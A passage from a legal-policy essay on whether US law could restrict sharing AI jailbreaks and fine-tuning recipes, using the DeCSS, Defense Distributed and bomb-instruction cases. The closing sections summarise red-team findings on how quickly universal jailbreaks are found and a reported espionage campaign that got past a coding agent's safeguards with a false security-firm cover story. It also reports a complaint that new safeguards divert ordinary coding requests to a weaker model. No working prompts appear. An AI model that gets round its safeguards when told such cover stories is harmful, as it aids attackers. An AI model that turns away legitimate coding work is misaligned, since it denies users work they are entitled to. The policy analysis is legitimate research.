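When Kaplan first ordered Corley to take DeCSS down, Corley obeyed but kept linking to other sites that had it, which he called "electronic civil disobedience". The final order banned those links too. Kaplan recognised that people might stop linking to useful pages if they could be liable for anything on them. He therefore required clear and convincing evidence that the people responsible for a link:

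- knew that the program was on the other site
- knew that it was circumvention technology that nobody could lawfully offer
- created or kept the link in order to spread it

The Second Circuit upheld the ban on Corley's links but did not decide whether the First Amendment requires a test this strict. It rejected his arguments that the studios had to prove he intended harm and that a link deserves the same protection as a printed address. The judges reasoned that police have time to act after a newspaper prints the address of a shop selling obscene books, whereas a link makes the material instantly available worldwide.

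In *The Dubious Logic of Prohibiting Journalists from Posting or Even Linking*, Hilden (2001) criticised the decision for its effect on journalists. The concern is fair. Kaplan's test should protect a reporter who links to a jailbreak to show readers what happened, because the reporter's purpose is not to spread it. But Corley also described himself as a journalist showing his evidence, and he lost. He had urged other sites to post the program, which presumably hurt his case.

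### The State Department and the Liberator

Defense Distributed, an organisation in Texas, publishes files for making guns, which it began posting in 2012. Its best-known design is the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that people can make on a 3D printer. People downloaded the Liberator files hundreds of thousands of times.

On 8 May 2013 the State Department wrote to Defense Distributed that it might have released technical data without authorisation, in breach of the ITAR. The Department told it to remove the files until it received an official decision on them. In nearly forty years of munitions controls, the Department had never taken such action against anyone for posting files online. Defense Distributed complied, then waited almost two years to learn that most of the files needed a licence. Meanwhile, anyone could still get copies from The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site.

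Defense Distributed sued in 2015 and asked for permission to post its files while the case continued. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, refused in September 2016 by two votes to one. Davis (2016), writing for the majority in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*, compared the harm that each possible mistake would cause. Wrongly refusing the request would deprive Defense Distributed of its rights for a time, but wrongly granting it would leave new files online "essentially forever", and the harm to national security would last as long.

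Davis did not decide whether the files were speech, whether posting them was an export or whether the ITAR imposed an unlawful prior restraint. He added that even a First Amendment violation "does not necessarily trump" the government's interest in national defence. His comparison would count against almost anyone who wanted to publish before trial, since nobody can recall a file from the internet. It would be most persuasive for a fine-tuning recipe aimed at an open-weight model and less so for a jailbreak of a closed model, whose developer might block the prompt long before trial.

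Judge Edith Jones dissented and accused her colleagues of "a rote incantation of national security". She thought intermediate scrutiny was too weak because the control was based on content. She also thought the control was a prior restraint. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought it "advisable", and the applicant could not challenge the refusal in court. The Ninth Circuit panel had found much the same faults in the encryption rules.

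Jones also argued that posting files for free on an American website is not an export. Export Law Blog summarises her view as being that exporting means sending something across a border for money. Her argument would help people who post information covered by the ITAR, whose parent statute does not define "export". It would help less under the EAR, because Congress defined the term broadly for dual-use items in 2018.

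Blackman (2017), one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, reported in *5th Circuit Denies Rehearing En Banc in Defense Distributed* that five judges voted for the full court to rehear the case, which was not enough.

### The settlement and the lawsuits that followed

The State Department settled in 2018, before any court had issued a final ruling on the First Amendment claim. It agreed to exempt the files from the ITAR and let Defense Distributed publish them. Washington and several other states sued almost immediately, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the exemption within days. He set it aside in 2019 because the Department had not followed the required procedures.

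In January 2020 the government issued rules to move the files to the EAR, under the clause that keeps gun files controlled even after someone posts them. The states sued again, and in March a different federal judge in Seattle blocked the move, so the files stayed under the ITAR. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling because it thought Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions, and the files then moved to the EAR. As a result, no appeals court has decided whether federal export controls on gun files violate the First Amendment.

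In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general told Defense Distributed to stop publishing printable-gun files for the state's residents. That November the legislature made it a crime to distribute certain digital instructions to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The law covers computer-aided design files and other code or instructions in the form of a digital model, if someone could use them to program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part.

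Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, challenged both measures. Courts in Texas and New Jersey argued for years over which should hear the case, and it stayed in New Jersey.

### The Third Circuit's test for functional code

On appeal, the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, ruled against Defense Distributed on 12 February 2026. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) wrote for all three judges and first considered whether the First Amendment covers the code at all. The government must justify its rule against a free speech objection only if the code is covered, and even then it may win.

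The plaintiffs had argued that the First Amendment protects all computer code. Krause disagreed with the *Junger* court, which had extended coverage to source code in general because programmers can use it to exchange ideas. She reasoned that almost any act can communicate something, and borrowed the law professor Orin Kerr's example that robbing a bank is an instructive way to teach someone how to rob one. She also rejected *Junger*'s comparison of code to a musical score, because playing music is always expressive, while code can make a machine do something that expresses nothing.

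Under Krause's test, whoever claims protection must show that the particular use of the code burdened by the rule involves "the expression or communication of ideas". The First Amendment does not cover purely functional code that has no expressive purpose, use or intent. Courts are to look for signs of expressiveness in:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code
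- how people use it in context, including how its writer or user interacts with it
- who is communicating through it and with whom, for example a programmer with another person or a person with a machine
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both
- what, if anything, it communicates

Krause did not say how much weight each of these has or what happens when they conflict. She did not need to, because she thought the plaintiffs had not pleaded any of them.

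The complaint listed many file types but did not identify which of the more technical ones were design files or files ready for a printer. It mentioned "files concerning" the Liberator, which could have meant a history of the pistol that the New Jersey law would not restrict. The plaintiffs also had not explained how people used the files or what ideas the files conveyed. They said only that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract". They had declined the trial court's offer to let them add details.

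Krause left open whether the First Amendment covers gun design files, and noted that the files do not fit neatly into the categories of source code and object code. She also did not decide which level of scrutiny would apply, or whether the New Jersey law is content-neutral, is a prior restraint or restricts too much speech.

Krause did reject the plaintiffs' argument that the law is too vague. They said nobody could know which files "may be used" to make a gun, since one programmer can use a file that is useless to another. She answered that the law covers a narrow category of digital files, and that whether a file can program a printer is a question of fact. A similar law on jailbreaks would be harder to defend, because it would cover prose, which is a much broader category.

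Both sides described the ruling in their own favor. Everytown Law, which supported New Jersey in court, overstated the ruling in the title of its article *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026). The judges dismissed one badly drafted complaint, and a better one might succeed. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) blames "legal technicalities and perceived factual deficiencies". That is more accurate, but it plays down the new test, which will affect later cases. Cody Wilson, the founder of Defense Distributed, told Courthouse News that the judges had purposely evaded the question.

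### The petition to the Supreme Court

The Third Circuit refused on 10 April to rehear the case. This leaves the February ruling in place unless the Supreme Court takes up the case (Knapp, 2026, *Court affirms computer code used to 3D-print firearms isn’t automatically protected speech*). The plaintiffs petitioned the Supreme Court on 10 August.

The Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), No. 26-184, shows that New Jersey at first declined to respond to the petition. The Court requested a response on 24 September, and the state filed one on 25 November, opposing review. By early December the Court had not announced whether it would hear the case. Its request for a response suggests that at least one justice was interested, but the Court rejects most petitions, including many for which it requests a response.

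Blackman and Flores (2026), writing for the plaintiffs in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, argue that the appeals courts now disagree about when a judge should consider what code does. Under *Junger*, a judge considers function only when weighing the government's reasons for regulating the code. Under the Third Circuit's test, a judge considers function earlier, and a plaintiff must plead signs of expression before the government has to justify anything. Blackman and Flores say this forces people to provide expert-level technical detail at the start of a case.

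Krause's opinion does conflict with *Junger*, whose reasoning she rejected by name. The petition also counts *Corley* and a 2022 D.C. Circuit decision, *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice*, as part of a consensus against her. These are weaker examples because the *Corley* judges also distinguished people who communicate through code from people who only give a computer commands, and the government in *Green* had conceded that the First Amendment covered the code.

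Blackman and Flores call the case ideal for settling the question, but it has some drawbacks. *Junger* concerned source code, and nobody has established that the gun files are similar to source code. The petition also asks the Court to decide whether the case belongs in Texas, and the Court could resolve that and send the case back there without ruling on code.

Other courts have started to use the test. CTRLPEW, a company involved in printable guns, sued California officials in federal court in Florida. On 27 February the judge called the Third Circuit's approach "persuasive" and refused temporary relief because the pleadings lacked the necessary facts. CTRLPEW's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), against California's attorney general and San Francisco's city attorney, may supply more of those facts.

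### Prompts, scripts, data and settings

*Corley* and the Third Circuit's test would treat the materials in Cases A to D differently, partly because a single package can contain prose, source code, data and settings.

The jailbreak in Case A is prose, but a person can paste it into a model without understanding it. Under the reasoning in *Corley*, this makes it more like a program than a recipe. But the *Corley* judges also mentioned early software that turned English descriptions into source code, and considered the English "clearly protected". They predicted that computers would increasingly be able to carry out instructions written for people, as language models now do.

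Someone who writes a jailbreak would therefore have a good claim that it is speech. That would not settle the case, since the court treated DeCSS as speech and still upheld the ban on posting it. A ban limited to prompts that reliably unlock serious dangers might survive intermediate scrutiny, but it would be vulnerable if it also restricted much other speech. Corley could remove DeCSS from his website and keep his article about it, but a jailbreak's explanation and its working prompt may be the same paragraph.

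Krause wrote her test for computer code, and a judge might not apply it to English. If a judge did, a publicly posted jailbreak would probably pass, because human readers can learn from it about a weakness in the model. A meaningless string of characters that a program had found might fail if someone posted it without comment. Someone who types a jailbreak into a model has a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than someone who publishes it, because the Second Circuit said that communication with a computer is never protected. The government could therefore ban using jailbreaks more easily than sharing them.

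In Case B, the prose of the preprint is scientific speech under either approach. The attack code is source code that one programmer shares with others, so it counts as speech under *Corley*, but a court could still order the researcher to remove the code and leave the paper. Under Krause's test, the researcher would have to plead what Defense Distributed left out, such as who reads the code, what it teaches them and how they use it to check the results. Someone doing ordinary research should not find this difficult.

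Researchers may still face legal threats. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* describes how Edward Felten, a professor who had defeated software protecting digital music, was warned that he could be liable if he presented his findings. The Act's exception for encryption research did not prevent that threat. Prosecutors also charged a Russian programmer, Dmitry Sklyarov, under the Act. Neither episode produced a definitive ruling.

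The package in Case C combines several kinds of material. The training script has some protection under *Junger*, but Krause would also ask what it is for and who receives it. The answers would count against a sender whose recipient only wants the altered model. Any notes the sender includes to explain the method are ordinary prose.

A person can read the sample requests and answers in the data, but their purpose here is to retrain a model. The samples do nothing until the script uses them, much as a gun design does nothing until other software and a printer use it. The plaintiffs in the New Jersey case called their files "mere information stores" for this reason, and Krause left open the status of such files. A researcher who publishes the same samples to show how little data it takes to remove a model's refusals has a stronger claim than the sender in Case C.

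The settings are numbers, such as how many times the script goes through the data and how much it changes the model at each step. Researchers report these numbers in a paper to describe how they ran an experiment, while a script loads them from a file to control what a machine does. Because Krause's test depends on use, the First Amendment might cover the numbers in the paper but not in the file. She compared code to aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as products rather than expression because pilots rely on them as they would on a compass. A settings file fits that comparison better than a script does because it contains no explanation for the person who uses it.

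The elicitation prompts in Case D are prose, and selling them does not remove their protection any more than selling a book does. The prompts don't bypass a safeguard, so the skeleton-key comparison fails and a law modelled on the DMCA would probably not cover them. *Vartuli*, an earlier Second Circuit case discussed in *Corley*, is a closer comparison. The sellers of a currency trading program told customers to follow its signals "with no second-guessing". The court let the government require the sellers to register because customers who used the program as intended would not exercise their own judgement.

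If the company in Case D tells its customers to paste in the prompts and collect the results, it resembles those sellers. If it sells the prompts with explanations, as training for security staff, it is more like a textbook publisher and would probably fare well under Krause's test too. If it keeps the prompts on its own servers and shows customers only the results, it communicates them only to the model and has little basis for calling them speech.

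## When instructions for crime can be punished

Even if a jailbreak is speech, the government can sometimes try to stop someone from publishing it or prosecute them afterwards. American courts allow prosecution much more readily, so a criminal law against some sharing of jailbreaks might survive even if a requirement to get a licence before publishing would not.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, asked the Department of Energy to check the accuracy of an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Officials decided that much of it was Restricted Data, a category of nuclear information that the Atomic Energy Act protects, and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine said it would publish the article anyway, and the government sued.

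In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) barred *The Progressive* from publishing the technical parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb while the case continued. The defendants said that all the information was already public. Warren found that some of it was not, and thought that selecting and combining the public parts took real expertise. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a bomb sooner. He reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", while a mistaken ruling against the magazine would infringe a cherished right.

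Eight years earlier, the U.S. Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam. Warren thought his case was different because the Pentagon Papers described past events, and because the Atomic Energy Act specifically prohibited disclosing Restricted Data with reason to believe that doing so would injure the United States or help a foreign country.

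Warren's order did not keep the information secret. Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)* recounts that other newspapers published it, the government dropped its case, and the magazine ran the article that November. No appeals court ruled on Warren's reasoning, and other judges don't have to follow it.

The government could cite the case if someone were about to publish a jailbreak that reliably produced working instructions for a weapon of mass destruction. Warren's point about combining public facts would help the government's argument, since a model can combine them. But most jailbreaks threaten nothing comparable to nuclear war. If the model runs on its developer's servers, a judge could also ask why the government doesn't give the developer the prompt to block. A fine-tuning recipe for an open-weight model would be a harder case, because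 the developer can't block its use.

The government would also need a substitute for the Atomic Energy Act, although Warren said he would have granted the order without it. Mark and Scher suggest the Act as a precedent for a law that would let agencies classify dangerous AI research. They think the government would still have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Warren found that Morland's article posed such a threat, even though a country would presumably have needed years to build a bomb from it, and another judge might take "immediate" more literally.

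### Edler and the Justice Department's opinions

Long before Daniel Bernstein sued over his encryption program, the government's own lawyers doubted that export licensing of information was constitutional. Their advice relied heavily on the Ninth Circuit's 1978 decision in *United States v. Edler Industries*.

Edler Industries, an American aerospace company, agreed to give a French company technical help with a tape-wrapping programme. The State Department refused the export licences, but Edler did the work anyway. The company was fined $25,000, according to Judge Ely's opinion for the Ninth Circuit. Vernon Edler received a suspended two-year sentence on condition that he spend ten weekends in custody.

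The Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial because the trial judge had read the rules too broadly. The court limited technical data to information "significantly and directly related to specific articles on the Munitions List". If the information also had peaceful uses, the exporter had to know, or have reason to know, that the recipient intended the prohibited use. The court thought the narrower rules controlled the conduct of helping a foreign company acquire military technology and did not interfere with protected speech.

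The same year, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the executive branch, considered the licensing of cryptographic ideas. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography* summarises the office's conclusion that the ITAR imposed an unconstitutional prior restraint without meaningful safeguards. The office thought the State Department might fix this by setting more precise standards and requiring the government to seek prompt court review. The *Bernstein* panel later looked for similar safeguards.

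The State Department then proposed narrower rules. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981) considered three situations:

- **Helping a foreign enterprise under a contract or similar arrangement.** The government may require a licence, because the information is part of conduct that it can regulate.
- **Promoting a sale of arms or technical data.** The government probably may require a licence, because advertising receives less protection.
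- **Sharing information without any connection to a foreign enterprise.** The government generally may not require a licence just because the speaker has reason to know that someone could take the information abroad and use it to make arms.

The lawyers gave two examples of people in the last situation, a university lecturer and an engineer talking to foreign friends at home. They allowed an exception for grave and immediate threats, such as giving an adversary important military information for current use against the United States.

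Four weeks later, the office applied the same reasoning to dual-use exports in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations* (1981). It did not think a court would make a professor get a licence before teaching foreign students something useful for overhauling computer chips. It suggested punishing harmful exports afterwards if the exporter knew or intended that the result would probably harm national security. It said this approach "could cover a far broader range of conduct". People could ask the Commerce Department for advice beforehand but would not have to.

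The State Department's next draft still had problems, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984). The draft now let people share technical data with a full-time foreign colleague without a licence, but required one for sharing it with a foreign student or friend. In a footnote, the Justice Department's lawyers wrote that they could not conceive of circumstances in which the government could constitutionally restrict the export of information already in the public domain.

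That footnote is hard to reconcile with today's controls on published gun files and encryption software. The government answers that software is different. When Philip Karn relied on the opinions in his dispute over the encryption disk, the U.S. Department of State replied that they concerned technical data, not a product that performs a function. It could also argue that a fine-tuning script is such a product, but it would be harder to argue this about a jailbreak in plain English.

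The opinions do not bind courts, but they suggest sensible distinctions. In Case C, someone who sends a fine-tuning package under an arrangement with a foreign weapons laboratory resembles Edler. The person who posts a prompt in Case A is more like the lecturer. The lawyers also denied that charging a fee turns technical information into commercial speech, which helps the company in Case D.

### Urging a crime and helping with one

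Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court's main ruling on incitement, the government may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it.

*United States v. Al-Timimi* (Wynn, 2026) shows how much this rule protects. Five days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Ali Al-Timimi, a lecturer at an Islamic centre in Virginia, urged a group of men to leave the country and join armed fighters abroad. He recommended a militant group's training camps in Pakistan, and several of the men went. He received a life sentence. In January 2026 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered his acquittal on the remaining charges because he had not urged a concrete criminal plan or given operational help with a particular offence.

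A jailbreak normally contains no call to act, and its readers may use it months later or never, so a prosecutor could rarely treat it as incitement. But it does provide assistance, and the law on aiding and abetting protects speech less.

The leading case on published instructions is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, which the Fourth Circuit decided in 1997. Paladin had published *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. A man who followed many of its instructions murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse, and the victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting. The court held that the First Amendment did not bar the claim, because the book gave detailed practical instructions and did not just argue for murder in the abstract.

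Paladin made the case unusually easy for the relatives by conceding, for the purposes of a motion to get an early ruling, that it had intended criminals to use the book. Someone who posts a jailbreak would be very unlikely to concede that. The case also settled before trial, so no jury had to infer a publisher's intent from a book that other readers bought out of curiosity.

In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court considered a law that punishes anyone who "encourages or induces" a foreigner to enter or live in the country illegally. Read literally, the law might have covered a grandmother who told her undocumented grandson that she hoped he would stay. The Court gave the words their narrower criminal-law meaning of intentionally soliciting or facilitating a violation, and upheld the law. If Congress made it a crime to "encourage" the misuse of AI models, a court might uphold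 that law by reading it the same way, but the law would then cover few people who merely publish a prompt.

The government has more power when the help goes to a foreign terrorist organisation. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on material support to such groups, even as applied to people who wanted to teach them to resolve disputes peacefully. The supporter must know that the organisation is designated as terrorist or engages in terrorism, but need not want to further its violence. An American who trains a designated group to jailbreak chatbots could therefore commit a crime even if the group said it only wanted help with translation. The ban covers support given in coordination with the group or under its direction, but not independent advocacy. The Court did not say that it covers a public post that a member happens to read.

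### The law against teaching bomb-making

Aiding and abetting normally requires that someone commit the crime. In the 1990s Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a law that would apply earlier, when one person taught another to make a bomb. A summary in the files of the White House's Domestic Policy Council describes her proposal as filling a gap left by the laws on conspiracy and solicitation. The proposal would have covered people who intended the information to be used for a federal crime or knew that this was likely.

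In the U.S. Senate's 1997 debate on the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998*, a supporter of the amendment complained that the Senate had passed it twice by unanimous consent, but negotiators with the House had removed it both times. In 1996 Congress asked the Justice Department to study the question instead.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Availability of Bombmaking Information* (1997) distinguished advocacy and general publication from giving someone information as part of a crime, as an accomplice does. The Department found that anyone could easily get bomb-making instructions from books and the internet, and said a new law would have to leave legitimate publishing and teaching alone. It supported legislation but proposed changes to Feinstein's text. Its discussion of knowledge considered a speaker who knows that a "particular recipient" plans a crime, which is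 much narrower than knowing that some reader probably does.

Congress passed 18 U.S.C. § 842(p) in 1999. It creates two offences involving explosives, destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction. Paragraph (2)(A) prohibits teaching others to make or use these things, or distributing information about them, with the intent that someone use the teaching or information for a federal crime of violence. Paragraph (2)(B) prohibits giving the teaching or information to someone while knowing that they intend to use it for such a crime.

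The Fourth Circuit considered the knowledge offence in the case of Christopher Arthur, who sold military-style manuals and training. After one of his customers died violently, the FBI found fourteen live pipe bombs at the customer's home, identical to ones in Arthur's manuals. An informant then told Arthur that federal agents had visited the informant's house and would probably return. Arthur spent three hours teaching him to defend it, partly with explosives. Arthur received 25 years in prison, including 20 for the teaching.

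In *United States v. Arthur* (2025), the court upheld the law by two votes to one, with Judge Agee writing for the majority. Arthur argued only that the law punished too much protected speech by other people, not that the First Amendment protected his own lesson. Agee answered that the law applies mostly to speech integral to a crime, because the teacher supplies the means while knowing the pupil's plan. He compared giving the lesson to handing over the explosives.

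The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fourth Circuit (2-1) Upholds Ban on Teaching Any Person How to Make* (2025) reports that Judge Gregory dissented, arguing that the government should have to prove that the speaker intended the crime. Courts can treat a person who deliberately avoids the truth as knowing it, so a professor lecturing on combustion might face prosecution after receiving a threatening letter from someone in the audience. Gregory reasoned that speakers know their own intentions but can only guess at their listeners', so cautious speakers will stay silent. The majority replied that knowledge can't be so easy to prove, since this appeared to be one of the first prosecutions under the provision in 26 years.

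The majority's reply is reasonable, but some people may have kept quiet out of fear even though prosecutions are rare. Gregory's example of the professor is weak, though, because a lecturer would seldom know a listener's actual plan from one letter.

Section 842(p) already applies to someone who jailbreaks a model, gets instructions for a bomb and sends them to a person they know is planning an attack, even though a model wrote the instructions. A general-purpose jailbreak is harder to bring under the statute because it contains no information about explosives.

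### Passwords and hacking tools

An offence in the federal computer crime statute looks closer to sharing jailbreaks. Section 1030(a)(6) of Title 18 prohibits trafficking in "any password or similar information" through which someone can access a computer without authorisation. A defendant must have acted knowingly and with intent to defraud, and the trafficking must affect interstate or foreign commerce or concern a computer used by or for the federal government.

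Most jailbreaks do not seem to fit the offense, because they change a model's answers and don't give anyone access to a computer. A prompt that made an AI agent reveal another customer's files would fit better. Someone who published that prompt as a warning would still not be covered, because the offense requires intent to defraud.

Britain has a broader offence in section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990. It covers anyone who makes or supplies an article intending it to be used for a computer crime, or who supplies one "believing that it is likely to be used" for one. An article includes a program or data in electronic form, so a saved prompt could qualify. A British seller of prompts for writing exploits might commit the offence without knowing which customer was a criminal.

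That wording worried security researchers because criminals also use their testing tools. A supplier can believe misuse is likely and still have good reasons to supply the tool. In the United States, a similar rule for published prompts would face most of Gregory's objections and lack the safeguard of a known recipient.

Lawmakers can also define an offence by what an AI tool is for. The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, proposed to ban making, possessing or supplying tools made or adapted to generate sexual images of children. The ban could cover a retrained image model, and perhaps the files for retraining one. This approach works well when a tool has almost no legitimate purpose. It works less well for general jailbreaks, because they are also useful to the people who repair safeguards.

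### Volokh's proposal

Eugene Volokh, a law professor who has written extensively on free speech, addressed the wider problem in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005). Much information that helps criminals also helps other people, and a publisher cannot send it only to the law-abiding ones. He argued that the First Amendment should protect such speech except in three situations:

- the speaker tells a few people who the speaker knows are likely to use it for crime
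- the speech has virtually no lawful use, as with other people's passwords
- the speech could cause extraordinarily serious harm, on the scale of a nuclear attack or a plague

Volokh distrusts intent as a test for punishing material published to everyone. Two people can post the same text, one to expose a weakness and the other to cause chaos, and do equal harm. A jury would often have to guess the motive, and might base its guess on the author's politics. An anarchist who posts a jailbreak would then be more likely to be punished than a professor who posts the same one.

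The judges in *Rice* gave intent much more weight. They thought it protected ordinary publishers, because few of them want their readers to commit murder. Gregory also relies on intent, but to narrow the law. He would require it even when the speaker deals with one known recipient, where Volokh would accept knowledge. Volokh seems right about public posts, since prosecutors would have little evidence of intent beyond the author's other opinions. For private transfers, the messages between the parties often show what each knew, so requiring knowledge is more workable.

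His exception for extraordinary harm does not specify how likely the harm must be. A jailbreak might get a model to explain only part of how to produce a pathogen. If a remote chance of a plague were enough, the exception could cover a great deal of information about biology.

### Drafting a jailbreak offence

A law based on § 842(p) might punish anyone who gives another person a prompt, or data and code for retraining, that makes an AI model more willing or able to help with a listed crime, if the person who gives it:

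- intends that someone use it to commit or further a listed crime, or
- knows that the recipient intends to use it in that way.

The list could include federal crimes of violence, offences involving weapons of mass destruction and serious attacks on computer systems. Congress would have to add the computer attacks, because much hacking is not a crime of violence.

Under this draft, a prosecutor would look at what a prompt could do when the defendant shared it. Officials would not need to set a success rate, classify each prompt or decide whether control ends once a developer blocks it, as they would if jailbreaks were on an export list. The draft also covers elicitation prompts, which export rules based on bypassing a safeguard would miss. Nobody would need permission to speak, so the objections to licensing in *Bernstein* would not apply.

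In Case A, the person who posts a jailbreak publicly would usually commit no offence. Agee read the knowledge offence in § 842(p) as requiring a specified recipient whose plan the speaker knows about when sharing the information. Knowing that one of ten thousand readers will probably misuse a prompt would not be enough. The poster could still be guilty under the intent provision, for instance if the post urged readers to use the prompt against hospitals. Volokh's objection would apply if prosecutors had to infer the intent from less explicit remarks.

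The researcher in Case B would not commit the offence by posting the preprint and the attack code. If a reader later wrote that they were attacking a power company and needed help getting the code to work, the researcher could commit the offence by helping. Merely learning of the reader's plan after publication would not make the original post a crime.

In Case C, the sender of the fine-tuning package would be guilty if they knew that the recipient wanted to use the altered model to help make a nerve agent for an attack. Sending it to a hobbyist in France would be lawful. Unlike export law, the offence would also apply if both people were in Ohio. But it might not cover sending the package to someone who works for a foreign army, because that person's weapons work may not be a crime under American law. The Justice Department's lawyers noticed this difficulty in *Edler* and concluded that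 the government could still regulate an American who helped. Export controls would therefore remain useful for some transfers to foreign governments.

The company in Case D could sell its prompts to a bank and, unknowingly, to a gang posing as a security firm. It would become liable if a customer revealed a plan to attack someone's network and the company kept supplying prompts. It could not escape liability by telling its staff to delete such messages unread, since a court might treat that as knowledge. The draft would not require the company to investigate every customer, although a cautious company might do so.

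The mental element therefore excludes most of the people who spread jailbreaks widely, including those who are careless, curious or looking for attention. It also makes the remaining cases hard to prove. In Arthur's case the government had a recording of the lesson, but people who trade recipes under pseudonyms may never discuss what the recipes are for.

Congress could lower the standard to recklessness, which would make a person guilty for consciously ignoring a substantial risk of misuse. That would make it easier to prosecute someone who posted a recipe for removing the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model and did not care who used it. It would also put the researcher in Case B at risk of prosecution for publishing the code while knowing that criminals read preprints.

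## Whether controls on sharing would reduce harm

A law against sharing jailbreaks or fine-tuning recipes would prevent harm only if people who wanted to misuse a model could not easily do so without them. An attacker who can't get a jailbreak from someone else may find a new one, or switch to a model that doesn't need one. How easy that is depends largely on whether the model runs on its developer's servers or on the attacker's own machine.

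### How hard jailbreaks are to find

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but some models now take much longer to jailbreak. An expert took 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one leading model as in another released six months earlier. Both models were released in 2024 or 2025.

CNAS reports that by January 2026 testers had spent more than 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts to break Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak. Attackers have since caught up. In February AISI developed a stronger method of searching for jailbreaks in closed models. In April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. It also jailbroke Claude Fable 5 within hours for single exchanges, and within days for longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

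*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the AI safety research group FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than about $14,000, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to break. Fable 5 did better in these tests than in AISI's, perhaps because Anthropic had added a classifier by then, or because AISI had better methods.

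All these tests measure how quickly skilled people find some jailbreak, not how often two people find the same one. An attacker needs only one that works, so speed is usually the more useful measure for policy. CNAS also says that within days of Fable 5's release, US officials heard that researchers at several companies besides Amazon had jailbroken it. If those reports were right, restricting Amazon's method would have left the other companies' methods in circulation.

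The cost estimates are the best argument for restricting sharing. An intelligence agency or a successful ransomware gang can easily spend $14,000 on a jailbreak, but most lone attackers probably won't. Once someone posts a working prompt, they can all use it for free. Sharing therefore matters most for the best-protected models and hardly at all for models that anyone can break in an afternoon.

Well-funded attackers can get past a model's safeguards without relying on prompts that others have shared. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic revealed in November 2025. Anthropic believes a Chinese state-backed group used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 companies and government bodies, and that the agent did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The group got past the safeguards by pretending to be a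 legitimate security firm, a kind of cover story that attackers can invent themselves.

### Whether jailbreaks carry over to other models

A shared jailbreak does more damage if it works on models besides the one its author tested. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) reports automated attacks on eight open-weight models. Attacks spread over several messages succeeded 26 to 93 percent of the time, two to ten times as often as single-message attacks. Every model was vulnerable, so someone who learns a general method can probably use it widely. But the rates varied widely and describe a class of attacks, so they don't show how often one exact prompt works on a second model.

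Many published prompts may no longer work on the model they were written for. A test from MLCommons, an industry group that writes AI benchmarks, could help check this. It grades a model's safety on ordinary requests, then applies widely known jailbreaks and measures how far the grade falls. If the fall is small, officials would have little reason to restrict those jailbreaks for that model.

### Repairing a hosted model

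Anthropic's new classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. Still, if one attempt in a hundred succeeded, and each attempt were independent, a user who tried 100 times would have about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. But Fable 5 runs on servers where Anthropic can monitor repeated attempts and close the user's account.

Blocking one jailbreak technique leaves others to find. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't determine how long the next jailbreak will take to find, and a developer can still make the search harder.

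When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, each company has to fix its own. Some developers have fixed a shared weakness after a researcher reported it, while others have kept releasing new models without addressing it. A control on sharing would be more useful while some of the affected models remained unfixed, but the developers of those models would also have a weaker case for asking the government to protect them.

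Fixing jailbreaks can make a model less useful for legitimate work. Katie Moussouris complains on Luta Security's website that Fable 5 now sends coding and debugging requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 when they trigger the new safeguards. She adds that most organisations will never qualify for access to Mythos. A developer that expected fewer jailbreaks to circulate might be able to block fewer innocent requests, which is a modest argument for controls.

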